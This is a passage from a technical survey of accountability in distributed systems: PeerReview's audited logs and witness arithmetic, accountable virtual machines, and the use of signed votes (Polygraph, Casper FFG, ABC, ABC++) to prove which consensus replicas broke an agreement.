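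Few programs are deterministic as written, but some sources of variation are easy to remove. If a program uses a pseudo-random number generator, the snapshot can include its seed so that the replay draws the same numbers. If the program depends on the time, the log can record when each event happened for replay on a virtual clock. If it handles several jobs at once, the log can record the order in which they finished.

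Linux's file system was harder to make deterministic, even though it was well understood and its source code was public. To audit file servers, Haeberlen and colleagues had to write a 467-line kernel patch. The original code sometimes used the current process's ID as a random number when choosing where on the disk to put data, and process IDs differ from machine to machine. The patch derives that choice from the current timestamp instead and lets the auditor set the timestamps during replay. Separate software in front of the server also had to delay requests that might conflict, such as a read and a write of the same file, and issue them one at a time.

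Replay also exposed unexpected bugs. In ePOST, a peer-to-peer email service, Haeberlen and colleagues found several race conditions, which are errors that depend on the exact timing of events. These bugs tend to occur in the original run or in the replay but not in both, so they show up as a mismatch, and the evidence helps a programmer reproduce them. The researchers count this as a benefit, along with finding differences between two implementations of the same protocol. In a live system with penalties, such mismatches would be a nuisance, because replay cannot distinguish a race condition or an honest difference of interpretation from a lie.

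Since any node can audit the program's past and present states, a log must not contain anything confidential. Designers therefore have to keep encryption keys and private text outside the audited part, where PeerReview cannot detect faults. In ePOST, PeerReview audited storage and the routing of messages between computers, but not encryption or mail handling.

### How many witnesses a node needs

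The choice of witnesses depends on who runs the system. A single organisation can set aside dedicated machines. Companies that exchange Internet traffic can witness their partners, and the customers of a web service can witness its servers. In a peer-to-peer network, PeerReview assigns witnesses at random by comparing node identifiers. This works only if nodes can't choose their own identifiers, because otherwise a faulty node could arrange to have colluding witnesses.

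Each node needs *pN* witnesses, rounded up, to guarantee that every faulty node has at least one correct witness, where *N* is the number of nodes and *p* is the largest fraction that may be faulty. If up to 10 percent of 1,000 nodes may be faulty, each node needs 100 witnesses. A faulty node is itself one of the 100 that may be faulty, so at most 99 of its witnesses can be faulty.

The number drops sharply if the operator accepts a tiny risk. If witnesses are random, all *w* witnesses of a given node are faulty with probability *pʷ*. The chance that this happens to at least one of *N* nodes is 1 − (1 − *pʷ*)^*N*. Keeping it below a chosen value *q* requires

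*w* = ⌈ ln(1 − (1 − *q*)^(1/*N*)) / ln *p* ⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For *N* = 1,000, *p* = 0.1 and *q* = one in a million, the logarithm in the numerator is about −20.72 and ln 0.1 is about −2.30, which gives 9 witnesses instead of 100. At 10 percent faulty, a tenfold larger system needs only one more witness. The fraction of faulty nodes matters more, and at 30 percent the same calculation gives 18.

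With nine witnesses, ten machines execute every request, compared with two in the small example at the start. By the same arithmetic, masking faults with a randomly chosen group of replicas would need nearly 90 members to bring the chance that more than a third are faulty below one in a billion, which is the risk that nine witnesses achieve for a single node.

The formula assumes that witnesses fail independently, and it describes a single moment. Where nodes come and go, a node gets new witnesses over time. Haeberlen and colleagues regard some turnover as useful because a set of witnesses that happens to be all faulty doesn't last. But they note in the technical report that a node can fork its log unnoticed if its last correct witness leaves before a new one takes over.

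The operator can make a similar trade in the consistency protocol. A witness with an authenticator to pass on can send it only with some probability *r* and otherwise discard it. The hardest case to catch is a faulty node that forks its log and puts a single message in the second branch, addressed to an accomplice. To catch it, at least one correct witness of the accomplice must send the authenticator to at least one correct witness of the node that forked. There are *w*² pairs of witnesses, and in each pair both are correct with probability (1 − *p*)². If *m* is the tolerated probability of missing the fault, the technical report requires (1 − *r*(1 − *p*)²) raised to the power *w*² to be at most *m*, and therefore

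*r* = (1 − *m*^(1/*w*²)) / (1 − *p*)²

The conference paper prints this formula with 1 − *m* in place of *m*. That must be a mistake, because nodes would then send fewer authenticators when they wanted a lower chance of missing a fault. With nine witnesses, 10 percent faulty nodes and *m* = one in a million, the correct formula gives *r* ≈ 0.19. This reduces the transmissions per message from 81 to about 16, and the number never exceeds about 17 however many witnesses there are. The derivation treats the pairs as independent even though they share members, so the true chance of a miss can be several times higher than *m*.

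### Catching a censor and a freeloader

Haeberlen and colleagues tested PeerReview on ePOST, an email system in which users' computers jointly store everybody's encrypted mail, on a video broadcast in which viewers' computers relay the stream to each other, and on a group of file servers that audit one another.

In the first experiment, three faulty ePOST nodes tried to censor an object chosen so that they held all its regular copies. Node A stored the object and left the system. Ten seconds later node B asked for it, and the three nodes replied that it didn't exist. A and B were never online at the same time, so they couldn't have detected the lie by contacting each other. Without PeerReview, ePOST couldn't identify the faulty nodes and had to fetch the object from a slow archive for every request, which could continue indefinitely. With PeerReview, the other nodes exposed the three after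 their first false reply. ePOST then treated them as if they had left, restored new copies from the archive, and answered later requests at once.

Masking would have done worse in one respect here. Faulty nodes held all three copies, so a vote among them would have confirmed that the object didn't exist. But ePOST recovered the object only because an independent archive still had it. PeerReview identified the nodes to remove but did not help preserve the data.

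The second experiment put one freeloader among the 100 viewers of a video stream and gave each viewer two witnesses. A cooperative viewer forwarded its share of the video. The freeloader was either "reluctant", forwarding a piece only after its witnesses challenged it, or "silent", never forwarding anything. Without PeerReview, either kind of freeloader would have received the whole video without forwarding any of it. With PeerReview, the reluctant viewer still got most of the video in time, but it sent more data than a cooperative one because it eventually had to forward every piece and also answer a stream of challenges. The other nodes exposed the silent viewer and stopped sending it the video.

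PeerReview never has proof against the reluctant freeloader, because each delay could have been caused by a slow connection. Its challenges still discourage delay, but only because answering one uses about as much bandwidth as doing the job properly. They would not deter a node that wants to cause harm rather than save bandwidth.

These tests show that the mechanism works as designed against faults that its designers wrote. The faulty nodes followed a fixed script and didn't adapt to being audited, and neither experiment measured deterrence. The Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, where the project was based, argues on the project's website that accountability discourages selfish behaviour because "all faults are guaranteed to be detected eventually". The paper's guarantee is narrower. It covers only faults that affect a correct node, and a node that stays silent is guaranteed only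 to be suspected, not proven faulty.

### What checking costs

Signing slows down individual messages. Haeberlen and colleagues measured the delay with a file-server request that does nothing, so almost all the time was overhead. The servers had two 2.5 GHz processors and a fast local network.

| Configuration | Average time per request (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| Plain file server | 78 |
| With a program that intercepts requests | 113 |
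| PeerReview with dummy signatures | 144 |
| PeerReview with 1024-bit RSA signatures | 1,624 |

Nearly all of the twentyfold increase comes from cryptography, because each request involves two messages that the sender must sign and the receiver must verify. An extra 1.5 milliseconds matters to a busy local file server but is negligible across the Internet, where a round trip takes tens of milliseconds. A faster signature method would have cut the cryptographic part to less than 0.25 milliseconds on the same machines. Signing also divides well between processors: one processor handled 3,900 empty requests a second, and two handled 7,500.

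Replay reduces throughput. If nodes witness each other, a node with *w* witnesses must also replay the work of *w* other nodes, which leaves 1/(*w* + 1) of its capacity for its own clients. In a test of four file servers with two witnesses each, throughput for random reads dropped to about a third. When requests came in short bursts and the servers delayed auditing until after each burst, they nearly matched the unmodified server. This supports the earlier argument that detection needs capacity for average load rather than peak load. Under constant load, a node with nine witnesses would have a tenth of its capacity left. The file servers also needed extra disk space, because each witness kept a full copy of the data it audited to avoid repeatedly downloading snapshots for replay.

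The PeerReview paper measures network traffic by replaying one day of messages from a real ePOST deployment with 25 users. With five witnesses per node, average traffic rose from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second. Audits account for most of the increase when there are few witnesses. Audit traffic grows in proportion to the number of witnesses, while consistency protocol traffic grows with the square of that number. Each log grew by 14.4 megabytes an hour, or about 125 gigabytes a year.

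From these figures, the paper estimates how large an ePOST network could be if each user had an upload speed of 512 kilobits per second and at most 10 percent of nodes were faulty. Such a connection could support 13 witnesses, so the full guarantee is feasible for about 130 nodes. Accepting a one-in-a-million risk that a node's witnesses are all faulty, and the same risk of missing a fault, raises the estimate to more than 10,000 nodes. Both estimates are extrapolated from the 25-user trace. The video broadcast experiment was run at different network sizes, and with the same two relaxations it scaled to at least 1,000 nodes.

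### Randomness and unmodified software

Storing a random generator's starting value in the snapshot makes replay possible, but also lets every auditor predict the node's future choices. If a server bills customers on the basis of random samples, for example, a customer who knew when the server would sample could stay idle at those moments. *CSAR* (Backes, Druschel and colleagues, 2009) solved this problem with a generator that produces a proof along with its numbers. An auditor can verify that the node generated the numbers so far correctly without being able to predict the next ones.

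Another limitation is that each program must be adapted to PeerReview, which requires the program's source code and detailed knowledge of how it works. *Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) removes this requirement by running the unmodified program and its operating system inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer. The software that runs the virtual machine records all incoming messages and anything else the program can't predict, such as the timing of interrupts, in a tamper-evident log adapted from PeerReview. Replaying the same events at the same points makes the whole simulated computer repeat its execution exactly, including race conditions, so a bug that depends on timing no longer causes a false accusation.

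Auditors don't have to trust the recording software, even though it runs on the suspect's machine. Suppose a player installs a cheat in an online game and also tampers with the recorder. If he changes the log of his messages, it no longer matches the authenticators that other players hold. If he leaves it alone, it contains the messages he really sent, and by definition no correct copy of the game could have sent them in response to the messages he received, so the replay fails whatever else the recorder wrote down.

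In a test on the game Counterstrike, the system could detect all 26 cheats downloaded from the Internet without advance knowledge of how they worked. The game's frame rate fell from 158 to 137 frames per second, network delay rose by about 5 milliseconds, and each player's log grew by about 148 megabytes an hour after compression. Most of the overhead came from recording the execution rather than from the signatures.

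The audit detected all 26 cheats, but they came from people who had no reason to evade this kind of audit, so the result may overstate the method's effectiveness. The audit establishes only that a correct machine could have sent the same messages given some possible local input. A robot hand that moves the mouse with superhuman precision would pass, as would a weather station that reports a false gale, because the audit doesn't check whether the local input is genuine.

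Full replay takes about as much computing as the original run, which is acceptable for an evening of gaming but less so for a program that runs all year. Haeberlen and colleagues therefore let the auditor check selected stretches of the log between two snapshots. However, a fault in an unchecked stretch can permanently corrupt the machine's state, and later stretches will replay correctly from the corrupted state. They recommend such spot checks where faults tend to recur and each does little harm, where the program often restarts from a clean state, or where the risk of being caught is deterrent enough. They also suggest always checking the stretches in which a fault would have lasting effects, such as those that create encryption keys.

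### Lazy witnesses and lost messages

PeerReview assumes that at least one of a node's witnesses does its job, but gives witnesses no incentive to do it. Auditing uses a witness's processor time and bandwidth, while everyone shares the benefits. A witness that skips its audits is faulty by PeerReview's definition, but replay won't reveal this because the reference implementation that auditors run covers the application and not the auditing software. If all of a node's witnesses skip audits to save resources, the node can cheat without being caught, even though none of them meant to help it.

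Diarra, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2014) addressed this problem in *FullReview*, a system with incentives for following the protocol. It shares only its name with the simplified design of 2007. They prove that following the protocol is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no node can do better by deviating if all the others comply. They tested the system on a video-broadcast protocol and on onion routing, which hides who is communicating with whom by passing messages through several relays. It detected faults despite selfish nodes and scaled as well as PeerReview, with slightly higher overhead. The proof does not cover groups that deviate together or nodes that accept a loss in order to do harm, so the system still needs a correct witness against them.

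PeerReview has another kind of weakness when messages are lost, because it relies on retries eventually succeeding. Xiao, Xiao and Wu found that message loss may be a key factor in how much accountability it provides in practice. Their 2017 paper *P-Accountability* proposes a score between 0 and 1 in place of a yes-or-no guarantee. An event's score is the fraction of the responsible parties that the system correctly identifies, and the system's overall score is the average over all events. If three network operators delay a packet and the system names only one, the event scores one third.

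The score suits networks in which perfect accountability is unattainable, but it assigns zero to both a false accusation and no accusation. PeerReview treats the two differently, allowing missed faults when witnesses are few but never the exposure of a correct node. Xiao and colleagues also adapted PeerReview to wireless networks in which messages hop from device to device, and tested the adapted version in simulation. In 2017 they wrote that accountability had seen little real-world use, although researchers had designed and tested several experimental systems.

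## Proving who broke an agreement

PeerReview can suspect a node that refuses to hand over its log, but it can't prove the node faulty. *Polygraph* (Civit, Gilbert and Gramoli, 2021) solved this problem for *consensus*, where replicas must agree on a single value, such as the order of two withdrawals. Its proofs consist of signed messages that correct replicas already hold, so culprits can't block an investigation by refusing to answer.

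Interest in such proofs grew with blockchains, which are shared records of transactions kept by many computers whose owners don't trust one another. Two conflicting versions of the record let somebody spend the same money twice. *Accountable safety* guarantees that if accepted results conflict, a stated number of replicas can be proved guilty without incriminating any correct one.

### What two quorums have in common

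Masking prevents conflicts as long as at most *f* replicas are faulty. Any two quorums share at least *n* − 2*f* replicas, which is *f* + 1 when *n* = 3*f* + 1, so at least one shared replica is correct and will not sign conflicting results. Accountability uses the same overlap to identify faulty replicas after a conflict. If two conflicting results each have a quorum, every replica in both quorums has signed both results and is therefore faulty.

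Suppose A, B, C and D keep the account from the first section, and C and D are both faulty. A accepts "80 first" on votes from A, C and D, while B accepts "70 first" on votes from B, C and D. Once A and B compare the votes they received, they can prove that C and D signed both orders.

With 100 replicas, *f* is 33, a quorum is 67, and any two quorums share at least 34 replicas. Causing a conflict therefore takes at least 34 attackers, and 34 are enough because they can join 33 correct replicas on each side to form two quorums of exactly 67. The evidence is 134 signatures, which anyone with the public keys can check. If there are more than 34 attackers, the proof may not name them all. Civit and colleagues point out that the extra attackers can stay silent, so no protocol can guarantee to convict more than about a third of the replicas.

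Proving which replicas broke an agreement depends on knowing which ones signed. Many protocols save bandwidth with *threshold signatures*, which combine partial signatures from many replicas into one short signature. This short signature shows that enough replicas signed but not which ones, so an accountable protocol needs ordinary signatures or a combined signature that lists its signers.

Proof also comes too late to prevent the conflict. Civit and colleagues show that if a consensus protocol for a partially synchronous network works whenever fewer than a third of the replicas are faulty, it can't also rule out disagreement above that limit, even if it is allowed to stop making progress there. It can't guarantee identifying even one culprit before the second of two conflicting decisions, either. This kind of proof depends on replicas signing conflicting messages, so if all 100 replicas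 share a bug and sign the same wrong order, it identifies none of them.

### Votes that change between views

The overlap argument is simple when both results come from the same round of voting. But real protocols vote repeatedly, because a slow leader or a lost message can spoil a round. A correct replica must sometimes change its vote so that the group can move on, and attackers can exploit this.

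PBFT, the masking protocol that Castro and Liskov published in 1999, works in *views*, each with its own leader. Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *BFT Protocol Forensics*, describe a version with these steps:

1. The leader proposes a value, and the replicas that find it acceptable sign *prepare* votes.
2. A replica that sees a quorum of prepare votes *locks* on the value and signs a *commit* vote.
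3. A replica that sees a quorum of commit votes accepts the value.
4. When the view ends, each replica sends the next leader a signed report of its lock. The leader attaches a quorum of these reports to its own proposal. A locked replica votes for a different value only if the reports show that a quorum is not locked on its current one.

Suppose C and D attack across two views. In view 1, A, C and D vote for "80 first", and A accepts it. The network delays messages to B, so B has no lock. In view 2, C is the leader and collects three lock reports. B truthfully reports that it has no lock, and C and D falsely report the same. C then proposes "70 first" with the three reports attached. B finds the proposal justified, votes for it, and accepts it once C and D have also voted for it.

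C and D each voted for "80 first" in view 1 and "70 first" in view 2, which a correct replica may do when the lock reports permit it. But both lied in their reports. Each signed a commit vote in view 1, which the protocol allows only after locking, and then signed a statement that it had no such lock. The proof therefore combines the commit votes of A, C and D with the lock reports of B, C and D, two quorums that overlap in C and D.

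Proving which replicas sent false reports requires someone to have kept the reports from that view. Each leader could attach the recent history of reports and proposals to its messages, but Civit and colleagues prove that this fails for PBFT and two later protocols of the same family, Tendermint and HotStuff, if the history covers fewer than *f* views. Attackers can arrange for faulty replicas to lead a run of consecutive views after the one with the false reports. When the correct replicas finally see a properly justified proposal, its attached history no longer includes those reports. They can tell that at least *f* + 1 replicas misbehaved, but not which ones.

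A longer history would probably work, but Civit and colleagues estimate that the replicas would have to exchange at least on the order of κ²*n*⁵ bits, compared with κ*n*⁴ for ordinary PBFT, where κ is the length of a signature.

### Polygraph: a justification for every value

Polygraph avoids the long history by making every replica justify its current value with signatures from the last two rounds. It builds on DBFT, an earlier consensus protocol that doesn't depend on a leader's proposal, and in its basic form it decides between 0 and 1. Each round goes as follows:

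1. Every replica sends the others its current estimate, 0 or 1, together with a *ledger*, a set of signatures that justifies the estimate. Replicas discard estimates without a valid ledger, apart from an exception in the first two rounds, when there is little to cite.
2. A replica takes an estimate seriously once 2*f* + 1 replicas have sent it. It then signs and sends an *echo* of the value it has received, preferring the value of that round's coordinator.
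3. The replica waits for *n* − *f* echoes. If they all contain a single value, it adopts that value. If they are mixed, it adopts 1 in an odd round and 0 in an even round.
4. A replica whose echoes all contain the same value accepts it if the value also matches the round, which means 1 in odd rounds and 0 in even ones. It then sends everyone the echoes as a *certificate*.

This is enough for agreement when at most *f* replicas are faulty. If A accepts 1 in round 3, any other correct replica's set of echoes includes one from a correct replica that is also in A's set, so it must contain a 1. The other replica therefore receives either all 1s or a mixture, and in an odd round it adopts 1 in both cases.

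The ledger rules matter when more replicas are faulty. A ledger that justifies a value not matching the round must contain *n* − *f* signed echoes of that value alone. If the value matches the round, the replica copies a ledger for the same value from the previous round.

Suppose again that C and D are faulty. A accepts 1 in round 3, with a certificate of echoes from A, C and D. If B accepts 0 in round 4, it must have received estimates of 0 in that round, each with a ledger from round 3. Because 0 doesn't match the parity of round 3, the ledger consists of three signed round-3 echoes containing only 0. Any three of the four replicas include at least two of A, C and D, so at least two replicas signed echoes in both the certificate and the ledger. A is correct and echoes only once in a round, so those two are C and D. B can prove this as soon as it compares the ledger with A's certificate.

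If B accepts 0 later, it still has the evidence by round 5. A replica that doesn't accept 1 in round 5 must have received an estimate of 0 with a ledger from round 4. Because 0 matches even rounds, that ledger is a copy of one from round 3 and contains the same incriminating echoes. Copying the ledger preserves the evidence, so replicas don't have to send the whole history.

To agree on an arbitrary value, such as a block of transactions, the replicas each propose one and decide together, yes or no, on each proposal. They adopt the first proposal that gets a yes. A faulty replica could also cheat by sending different values under the same proposal number, so Polygraph makes the broadcast of proposals accountable as well.

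The ledgers multiply the communication of the basic yes-or-no protocol by about *n*. Polygraph still processed more than 10,000 transactions a second in a blockchain on 80 machines spread across continents, with some overhead compared with the blockchain it extended.

### Casper FFG: two voting rules

Casper FFG, a 2017 blockchain design by Vitalik Buterin and Virgil Griffith, instead lets the chain split into branches and has *validators*, participants who have put down a deposit, vote on which branch is final. A validator is guilty if it breaks either of two rules, and anyone can check for a violation by comparing two of its signed votes.

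Casper looks only at *checkpoints*, blocks at regular intervals, which it numbers by height. A vote is a link from an earlier checkpoint, the source, to a later one on the same branch, the target. A checkpoint becomes *justified* when validators with two thirds of the deposits vote for a link to it from a checkpoint that is already justified. It becomes *final* when a link with the same support leads from it to the very next checkpoint. The rules forbid a validator to do either of the following:

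- cast two different votes whose targets have the same height;
- cast a vote that spans another of its own votes, so that one link starts earlier and ends later than the other.

If two conflicting checkpoints both become final, these rules make it possible to prove which validators are responsible. Suppose checkpoint X at height 5 is final, which means that validators with two thirds of the deposits voted for a link from X to its successor at height 6. Suppose a checkpoint on another branch, at height 5 or above, is also final. A chain of links, each with two-thirds support, leads from the start of the blockchain to that other checkpoint. If any link in the chain ends at height 5 or 6, it shares a target height with one of the links that made X final, and the validators who voted for both have broken the same-height rule. Otherwise some link must jump over both heights, say from 4 to 7, and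 the validators who voted for both that link and the link from 5 to 6 have broken the spanning rule. Any two groups that each hold two thirds of the deposits overlap by at least a third, so validators with at least a third of all deposits have provably broken a rule. Casper can then confiscate their deposits, provided the proof is available to everyone.

Casper's spanning rule serves the same purpose as PBFT's lock reports. Each Casper vote includes its source checkpoint, so a validator who abandons a final checkpoint reveals this in the vote itself. Civit and colleagues observe that Casper offers a weaker guarantee of progress than Polygraph. Validators can always cast a legal vote, but they are not guaranteed to ever settle on the same branch.

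### One extra vote

Civit, Gilbert and colleagues (2023), in *As easy as ABC*, found a way to make a consensus protocol accountable without redesigning it. Their transformation, ABC, works on any consensus protocol that doesn't rely on synchrony. It treats the protocol as a closed box and adds one vote:

1. Each replica runs the existing protocol and obtains a value *v*.
2. It signs a message that confirms *v* and sends it to everyone.
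3. It accepts *v* only after receiving confirmations of *v* from *n* − *f* replicas.

If at most *f* replicas are faulty, at least *n* − *f* are correct and all of them get the same value from the box, so enough confirmations arrive. If more are faulty, anything may have happened inside the box, including false lock reports that nobody saved. With the extra vote, though, two conflicting results require two quorums of confirmations, and every replica in the overlap has signed both results, as in the simple case.

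Suppose 34 of 100 replicas are faulty and have caused the box to give "80 first" to 40 of the correct replicas and "70 first" to the other 26. A result needs 67 confirmations to be accepted. Even if the faulty replicas confirm both results, "80 first" gets 74 confirmations and "70 first" gets only 60, so the 26 correct replicas wait indefinitely. To get both results accepted, the 34 faulty replicas must split the correct ones into two groups of exactly 33 and confirm both results, which proves that they are faulty.

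The added vote can turn a conflict into a stall, which is usually less harmful but harder to blame on anyone, because ABC guarantees proof of fault only when two correct replicas accept different values.

In normal operation, ABC adds two rounds of messages and on the order of *n*² bits. It uses threshold signatures to keep these messages small, but its proofs of guilt contain only messages with ordinary signatures, because once too many replicas are faulty, they can forge a correct replica's partial signature. After a conflict, the correct replicas exchange on the order of *n*³ messages to obtain their proofs. Civit and colleagues prove that no accountable consensus protocol can do better when the number of tolerated faults grows in proportion to *n*.

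### Evidence that depends on small details

Whether an existing protocol leaves usable evidence can depend on a single field in a message. Sheng and colleagues measure this *forensic support* with three numbers, (*m*, *k*, *d*). If more than *f* but at most *m* replicas are faulty, and two correct replicas accept conflicting values, then the messages that *k* correct replicas received are enough to prove at least *d* replicas guilty. Higher *m* and *d* are better, as is lower *k*. The best result for most protocols is (2*f*, 1, *f* + 1). With 100 replicas, one correct replica's records are then enough to prove at least 34 replicas guilty, as long as no more than 66 are faulty.

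| Protocol | *m* | *k* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBFT with signed votes | 2*f* | 1 | *f* + 1 |
| HotStuff, votes include a view number | 2*f* | 1 | *f* + 1 |
| VABA | 2*f* | 1 | *f* + 1 |
| HotStuff, votes include a hash | 2*f* | *f* + 1 | *f* + 1 |
| HotStuff, votes include neither | *f* + 1 | 2*f* | 1 |
| PBFT with shared-key authentication | *f* + 1 | 2*f* | 0 |
| Algorand | *f* + 1 | 2*f* | 0 |

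The last three rows show the easiest conditions for an investigator, who has the records of every correct replica and faces the smallest number of attackers that can break safety. Even then, the investigator can convict at most one culprit, and in two cases can't convict any. All these protocols are equally safe when at most *f* replicas are faulty, so ordinary safety tests would not reveal the difference.

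The result for signed PBFT is consistent with Civit and colleagues' proof that PBFT is not accountable, because the two papers assume different access to evidence. *Polygraph* requires the two disagreeing replicas to find the culprits from the evidence they already hold. Sheng and colleagues let a client ask all the other replicas for the missing lock reports. If at most 2*f* replicas are faulty, at least one of the 2*f* + 1 votes for the new value came from a correct replica that had seen the reports and so must have them.

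A PBFT variant that authenticates votes with shared keys leaves no evidence of who broke an agreement. Suppose replicas A and D claim to have accepted "80 first" and produce a vote from C, while B and C claim to have accepted "70 first" and produce a vote from D. Either A and D are lying and forged C's vote, or B and C are lying and forged D's. Each side holds the keys it needs for the forgery, so the records look the same in both cases, and any verdict would convict correct replicas in one of them.

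HotStuff reduces traffic by replacing the lock reports in the leader's proposal with the most recent quorum certificate of prepare votes that the leader knows of. A locked replica may switch to a new value if this certificate comes from a later view than its lock. Suppose C and D signed commit votes for "80 first" in view 5 and prepare votes for "70 first" in view 8. If each vote includes the view of the certificate that justified it, and that view is 3 in the votes from view 8, then the votes from the two views together prove that C and D ignored their locks.

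Without that number, C and D can claim that they saw a certificate from view 7, which would have released them. An investigator can't refute this claim, because other faulty replicas may be withholding that certificate. A hash of the certificate settles the matter only if somebody produces the matching proposal. In the worst case, the correct replicas that kept the votes are not the ones that kept the proposal, so the investigator needs records from *f* + 1 correct replicas.

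Algorand fails for another reason. It relies on synchrony, and randomly chosen committees vote in a series of steps. After some correct replicas have accepted a value, attackers can withhold their votes from other correct replicas, which then see too little support and switch to the opposite value. The attackers have signed nothing contradictory, and an outsider can't tell whether they withheld the votes or the recipients are lying about not receiving them.

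Sheng and colleagues also wrote a working detector for LibraBFT, a version of HotStuff that ran inside Diem, a cryptocurrency project backed by Facebook. They tested it with Twins, a technique that runs two copies of a replica under the same identity, so that the pair equivocates without anyone having to write malicious code.

### When all but two replicas are faulty

LibraBFT's result is (*n* − 2, 1, *f* + 1), a much higher *m* than the protocols in the table have. An investigator can therefore convict at least 34 of 100 replicas even if 98 are faulty. The limit is *n* − 2 because a disagreement requires at least two correct replicas.

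The other protocols have a lower limit, 2*f*, because the correct replicas may never receive the incriminating votes. With 67 or more faulty replicas out of 100, the attackers form a quorum by themselves. They can hold the decisive vote in private, abandon the old value there, and show the correct replicas only a later view that looks legitimate.

In LibraBFT, each block contains the certificate for an earlier one, and a replica can't vote for or accept a block without having its full contents. Any correct replica that accepts a result has therefore already received the chain of certificates behind it. Ledgers serve the same purpose in Polygraph, as do confirmations in ABC. If 98 of 100 replicas are faulty and the two correct ones accept conflicting results, each holds 67 signatures for its own result, and at least 34 replicas must have signed both. This overlap doesn't depend on how many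 of the other replicas are correct.

*Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye, Neu and colleagues, 2025) reconciles the published bounds by explaining that the limits Sheng and colleagues found apply to particular protocols, and that a suitably designed protocol can prove guilt when all but two nodes are faulty. Designers can achieve this by requiring each replica to receive the evidence for a result before accepting it, rather than relying on a promise that another node could justify it.

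Accountability to outside clients is less clear. *Polygraph* (Civit et al.) argues that nobody can hold replicas accountable to such clients once two thirds of the replicas are faulty, because the faulty ones can rewrite the record that clients see. But a client that collects and keeps all the signatures for every result it accepts is in much the same position as a correct replica, so the limit seems to apply only to clients that depend on the replicas to preserve the evidence.

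### Delays, absent replicas and the limits of blame

Accountable safety also implies *finality*, which means that a protocol stays safe even while messages are arbitrarily late. *Accountable Safety Implies Finality* (Neu, Tas and Tse, 2023) proves that if any conflict lets an investigator convict *f* + 1 replicas, the protocol is safe against *f* faulty replicas during such delays. This holds even if the protocol is guaranteed to be accountable only on a network that delivers messages instantly.

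The argument is easiest to follow with four replicas, A, B, C and D. Suppose a protocol is not final, so that D alone, if faulty, can exploit network delays to produce a conflict among the other three. Suppose also that any conflict on a perfect network convicts two replicas. Now imagine three other situations, all on a perfect network, in each of which only one of A, B and C is correct. The other two are faulty and pretend that the network is slow, delaying messages to and from the correct replica exactly as the real delays did. An investigator sees the same records in all these situations, so must name the same two culprits each time. At least one of them is A, B or C, say A. But A is correct in one of the situations, so the method would convict an innocent replica.

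The converse doesn't hold. The variant of PBFT with shared keys is safe during delays but proves nothing afterwards.

Designers therefore can't add accountability to a protocol while leaving its safety dependent on deadlines. SyncFin, an example from Neu and colleagues, adds a signed vote much like ABC's to a consensus protocol that needs a synchronous network. Conflicts now expose *f* + 1 replicas as faulty, and the combination is final. But if delays and one faulty replica lead A to sign one block and B to sign another at the same height, neither will ever sign the other's block. No block at that height is then guaranteed a quorum, even after the network recovers. ABC avoids this with up to *f* faults because the protocol it wraps already tolerates delays.

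The more silent replicas a protocol can survive, the fewer culprits it can prove guilty after a conflict. According to Neu and colleagues, a protocol that keeps working with *s* faulty replicas out of *n* can prove at most *n* − 2*s* guilty. With 100 replicas, a system that must survive 33 silent ones can prove 34 guilty. One that must survive only 20 can use quorums of 80, any two of which share at least 60 replicas, so it can prove 60 guilty. *Accountability and Reconfiguration* uses simple majorities as quorums for a task weaker than consensus. Its system keeps working as long as fewer than half the replicas fail, but a single lying replica can cause a conflict, and the system may be able to prove only one replica guilty.

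The trade-off is harshest for blockchains that aim to keep running with whoever happens to be online. Neu and colleagues show that such a protocol can't also have accountable safety, even if it promises to convict only one culprit, a result known as the *availability–accountability dilemma*. Suppose a broken cable divides 100 correct replicas into two groups of 50. Each group must assume that the others have gone offline, so it continues to accept new transactions. When the cable is repaired, the two records conflict although no replica broke a rule. A protocol with quorums of 67 would have stopped instead. Its users would lose service during the outage, but any conflict they later found would mean that some replicas had broken the rules.

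### What accountable consensus costs

Civit, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Accountable Byzantine Agreement and Beyond*, address the cost that remained in ABC, where every replica sends its confirmation to every other. In a network of 10,000 nodes, that is about 100 million messages for each decision, and every node must check thousands of signatures. Their new transformation, ABC++, splits the extra vote into two parts:

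- The *ratifier* has a randomly chosen committee sign the confirmations. Members prove with a cryptographic lottery ticket that they were entitled to vote. This takes one round, after which the nodes can accept the result.
- The *propagator* spreads the resulting certificates through the network, with each node passing them to a limited number of others. It has to check the lottery tickets on the way, or attackers could flood the network with fake certificates.

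Total extra communication then grows more slowly than *n*². If a conflict occurs, all correct nodes have the proof after two more rounds. Designers can have each node send fewer messages, but the number of extra rounds then grows with the logarithm of *n*. Civit and colleagues measured less than 50 milliseconds to combine and check a certificate, with a chance of failure below one in a trillion.

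| Method | Extra communication in normal operation | Proof available if | Culprits proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed PBFT, investigated afterwards | Almost none, but certificates must list their signers | At most two thirds are faulty | A third of all nodes |
| Polygraph, yes-or-no version | About *n* times the original protocol's | Two nodes are correct | A third of all nodes |
| ABC | Two rounds and about *n*² bits | Two nodes are correct | A third of all nodes |
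| ABC++ | Less than *n*², with one round before acceptance | A fixed share of nodes is correct | About a third of the committee |

The savings come with weaker guarantees. With a committee of 600 in the network of 10,000, a conflict would prove about 200 nodes guilty, compared with more than 3,300 under ABC. If the penalty is a lost deposit, attackers risk far less money under ABC++. ABC++ also assumes that an attacker can't take over a node until messages already on their way to it have arrived, and the underlying protocol must tolerate faults in slightly fewer than a third of nodes. For a network of 50 banks, ABC's simpler exchange is probably the better choice.

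Gramoli (2025), one of the designers, suggests using accountable consensus for blockchains that record the ownership of physical assets, so that a hacker who steals property can be identified. This would work only for some thefts. To make the blockchain accept two owners for the same house, a thief needs many nodes to sign conflicting decisions, and those nodes are provably guilty. But if the thief steals the owner's private key and uses it to transfer the house, the transaction is valid and the nodes all agree on it, so accountable consensus identifies no one.

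Accountability can also make agreement more efficient over time. Civit, Dzulfikar and colleagues (2025) study systems that reach agreement repeatedly, as a payment network does, and observe in *Repeated Agreement is Cheap!* that a weak form of accountability is enough to identify and exclude malicious nodes. Protocols for a single agreement must incur the worst-case overhead each time. But if every disruption exposes at least one culprit, 33 faulty nodes can disrupt at most 33 agreements before the group has excluded them all, and the overhead of those 33 becomes negligible when spread over the many thousands that follow.

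## Blaming a node that stays silent

Accountable consensus identifies culprits by the conflicting messages they signed. A replica can also stall the group by withholding its votes, which leaves no signed evidence against it.

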